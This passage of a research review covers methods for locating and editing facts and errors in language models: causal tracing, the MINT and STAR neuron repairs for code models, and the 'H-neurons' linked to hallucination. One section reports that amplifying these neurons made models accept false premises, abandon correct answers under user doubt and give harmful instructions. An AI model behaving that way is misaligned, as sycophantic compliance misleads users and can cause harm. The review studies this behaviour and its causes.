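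But high scores can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. Strengthening a correct fact is closer to repair than inserting a false one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

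Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing would show which layers store the fact, but not which layers researchers could edit to change it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues in response that some ways of locating facts are more useful than others. Its method edits the parts of the model that look up a fact, rather than the parts that turn the fact into an answer. The paper reports that these edits were more robust. After edits elsewhere, rewording the question or training the model a little more could recover the old fact. The two findings are compatible, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit worked immediately, while this paper measured whether it lasted. The newer result doesn't support causal tracing, however, because the more robust edits relied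 on a different method of locating facts.

### Neurons behind wrong code

In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) start from errors that models actually make when they write code. They compare the model's output with a reference answer and treat each wrong token as a separate failure. This gives every token a label, but it counts a correct program as wrong if it differs from the reference.

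Their method, MINT, repairs one wrong token at a time.

1. It scores each feed-forward neuron by combining its activation with its gradient for the wrong token, and keeps the ten highest.
2. It calculates a direction d that favours the right token over the wrong one. A neuron's outgoing weights r would become (r + αd) ÷ (1 + α), where α is the smallest value that makes the right token as likely as possible.
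3. It tries this patch on each of the ten neurons and measures how much it narrows the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.
4. It applies the best patch. If the model still chooses the wrong token, it patches another neuron, up to a limit of five.

Step 3 is an intervention meant to separate the neurons that can fix a failure from those that caused it. The separation is incomplete because MINT only tries neurons that scored highly in step 1. In the toy network of three neurons, A scores 0 because its activation has no effect on the output. It could therefore miss the shortlist, even though changing its outgoing weight is the repair without side effects. None of the four steps uses positive samples.

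MINT changed an average of one neuron for each failure it solved. In CodeLlama-7B, the share of tokens that matched the reference rose from 77.3% to 88.5% for lines of Python, from 82.5% to 87.7% for assembly code and from 58.0% to 80.9% for shell commands. Gu and colleagues measured these gains on the same examples they had repaired, so the results don't show whether the model would avoid similar errors.

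They tested that separately with 450 short code samples. After each repair, they checked 9 samples that needed the same correction and 14 unrelated ones that should not have changed. They also varied how MINT chose the neuron. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| How MINT chose the neuron | CodeLlama-7B, related | CodeLlama-7B, unrelated | StarCoder2-3B, related | StarCoder2-3B, unrelated |
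|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.3 | 5.3 | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| Shortlist by activation alone | 30.6 | 7.8 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Random shortlist | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Shortlist score, no trial patches | 4.0 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

With a random shortlist of neurons, MINT still consistently corrected the failing example, but the correction did not carry over to related examples. Repairing one example is therefore no evidence that the method found the right neuron. The choice of neuron affected whether the repair generalised, which is some of the clearest evidence that location matters in a language model.

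Using gradients as well as activations reduced the side effects, but on these two models it also made the repairs generalise less. The trial patches helped a lot on these models but made almost no difference on a third, CodeGen-2B. That model also had the largest side effects. Its results on unrelated samples changed by 15.6 points, so the paper's claim that MINT works "without causing side effects" is too strong.

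### Changing more neurons at once

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, a successor to MINT that can change many neurons together and repair several failures at once. STAR disables each layer in turn to measure the change in loss, selects the most important layers, and ranks their neurons by activation and gradient. It then calculates how much to change each weight to move the output towards the right token, and takes the direction of the change from the gradient. Like MINT, it scores neurons only on the failing examples.

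They compared STAR with MINT and with ordinary gradient descent, which changed all the outgoing weights of the feed-forward neurons. The table shows the share of tokens in CodeLlama-7B's output that matched the reference, again on the repaired examples.

| Method | Python lines | Assembly code | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.6% | 82.0% | 55.7% |
| MINT, one failure at a time | 82.5% | 85.8% | 65.7% |
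| STAR, one failure at a time | 94.7% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Gradient descent, several together | 90.9% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| STAR, several together | 94.9% | 88.3% | 94.6% |

STAR did best on CodeLlama-7B, but it also calculates the size of its changes differently, so its lead may not come from selecting neurons. It had no advantage on OpenCoder-8B, where gradient descent matched at least 99.7% of tokens on every task. STAR took 1.2 seconds per failure, compared with 2.7 for MINT.

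The side effects varied widely between models. Both scores in the next table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first measures how much a repair shifted the probabilities on related samples, and the second measures how well it left unrelated samples unaffected.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.007 and 0.993 | 0.000 and 1.000 | 0.001 and 1.000 |
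| STAR | 0.925 and 0.114 | 0.929 and 0.683 | 0.378 and 0.891 |
| Gradient descent | 0.988 and 0.039 | 0.959 and 0.336 | 0.904 and 0.525 |

On CodeLlama-7B, STAR disturbed unrelated predictions almost as much as gradient descent did. When Gu and colleagues limited STAR to far fewer neurons, it scored 0.011 and 0.987 on this model, much like MINT. As with image classifiers, the repairs that changed the model least had the fewest side effects and the least benefit elsewhere.

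MINT's near-zero scores on related samples conflict with the earlier paper, where the same measure was 0.300 for CodeLlama-7B. The later study limited how far any method could change the weights, which may have made MINT's patches too weak to generalise. The measure also ignores whether a repair makes the right token more or less likely on related samples, so the changes in accuracy from the earlier paper are better evidence.

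In one of the paper's examples, correcting a token had a side effect elsewhere in the same line. StarCoder2-7B had to write a shell command that submits a job, and it wrote "script" where the reference had "job". MINT and STAR both corrected that token, but the model then also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where the reference had "path".

### Neurons that predict false answers

Language models also state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes false answers from true ones.

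1. They asked a model each question from a trivia dataset, TriviaQA, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance.
2. They marked the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name, and separated them from filler such as "The answer is".
3. For each feed-forward neuron, they computed the size of what the neuron adds to its layer's output, divided by the size of the whole output. They averaged this over the answer tokens and over the other tokens.
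4. They trained a linear classifier on these numbers to pick out the answer tokens of false answers. Its training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to 0. The neurons that keep a weight above 0 are the H-neurons.

Correct answers affect the choice of neurons in two ways. The classifier has to tell them apart from false answers, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty's strength partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed.

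In the toy network, the measure in step 3 is 0 for A and 3 for C on every sample, but for B it is 2 on the positives and 4 on the negatives. The classifier would therefore correctly select B. But in a deep network, a neuron can add a lot to its layer's output without affecting the answer.

The method selected between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in six models. On new trivia answers, half of them false, classifiers using these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, except that Llama-3.1-8B's classifier was right only 43% of the time on the latter, less often than one using random neurons.

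This evidence is predictive, so Gao and colleagues also intervened. They multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model answered. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to:

- accept a question's false premise
- follow misleading information in the prompt
- abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it
- give harmful instructions

The increase was not always steady, and it was smaller in larger models. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, even at the expense of the truth. The intervention is evidence that the neurons help cause compliance, but it is less direct evidence about factual errors. Gao and colleagues say that suppressing the neurons is not an adequate remedy, because the model has to stay helpful.

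The neurons already predicted false answers in the base models, before the training that turns those models into assistants. In most of the models, that training changed these neurons less than other neurons. A method like NeuRecover, which looks for weights that changed between two checkpoints, would probably miss these neurons if it compared the base model with the assistant.

### Are they the only such neurons?

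*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 4-billion-parameter models, and detection worked again. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons predicted false trivia answers with an AUC of 0.81. Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in the same model.

The choice of specific neurons was much less certain. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across three datasets, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. When they resampled the training data and selected again, two selections shared only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

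The penalty on the classifier's weights explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same value. The classifier can give one a weight of 2 and the other 0, or give each a weight of 1. Both options produce the same predictions and the same penalty, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, so small accidents in the training data determine which neuron counts as an H-neuron. A penalty on the squared weights would be smaller when the weight is split evenly, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². When Cavus and colleagues penalized squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top ones.

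They also set the neurons' activations to 0 while the model answered 500 new questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | H-neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 46.7% |

Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drop in accuracy after suppression as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. On trivia, suppressing random neurons from the same layers produced more than half as large a drop, and the significance test compared suppression with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons.

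Accuracy may be the wrong measure here. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect when they labelled answers, and apparently did the same in this test. If suppression makes a model output "I don't know" more often, accuracy stays the same when a refusal replaces a false answer and falls when it replaces a correct one. Counting false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

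### One source of errors or many

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained the same kind of classifier on five models in six areas, including law, finance, science and moral judgement. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.783 within the area they were trained on, but 0.563, close to chance, in other areas. They conclude that different kinds of questions involve different neurons.

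The tasks may account for some of this gap. In several of these areas, the model chooses from a few fixed options. If it is usually wrong when it answers "yes", the neurons that support "yes" will predict its errors only on that task. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between datasets of open questions. Their trivia classifier had an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on questions people typed into a search engine, although the neurons selected separately for each dataset overlapped little.

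False citations show similar differences even within one task. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory. The researchers checked each reference's author, title, year, venue and identifier against a database, and searched the web when a case was unclear. Dividing a longer output into parts that are each right or wrong solves the problem of labelling it. Two experts reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

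Classifiers trained on Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states to detect errors in one bibliographic field, such as the author's name or the title, had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Errors in different fields therefore produce different patterns in the model's hidden states.

Chen, Quan and colleagues then selected neurons for each part of the reference, using the same measure of contribution as Gao and colleagues. They combined the two kinds of penalty and favoured neurons that appeared in repeated selections, which addresses the instability that Cavus and colleagues found. Suppressing these neurons made the references more accurate, and amplifying them made the references worse. Suppressing random neurons brought no improvement. This is more direct evidence about errors than the compliance tests provide, because the intervention changed how often the model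 was right.

Suppression can help only if the model's weights contain the right answer. When Qwen2.5-32B listed 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in only 13% of them. For many of the rest, it may never have learned the names, in which case suppressing neurons would not correct the error, whichever neurons were chosen.
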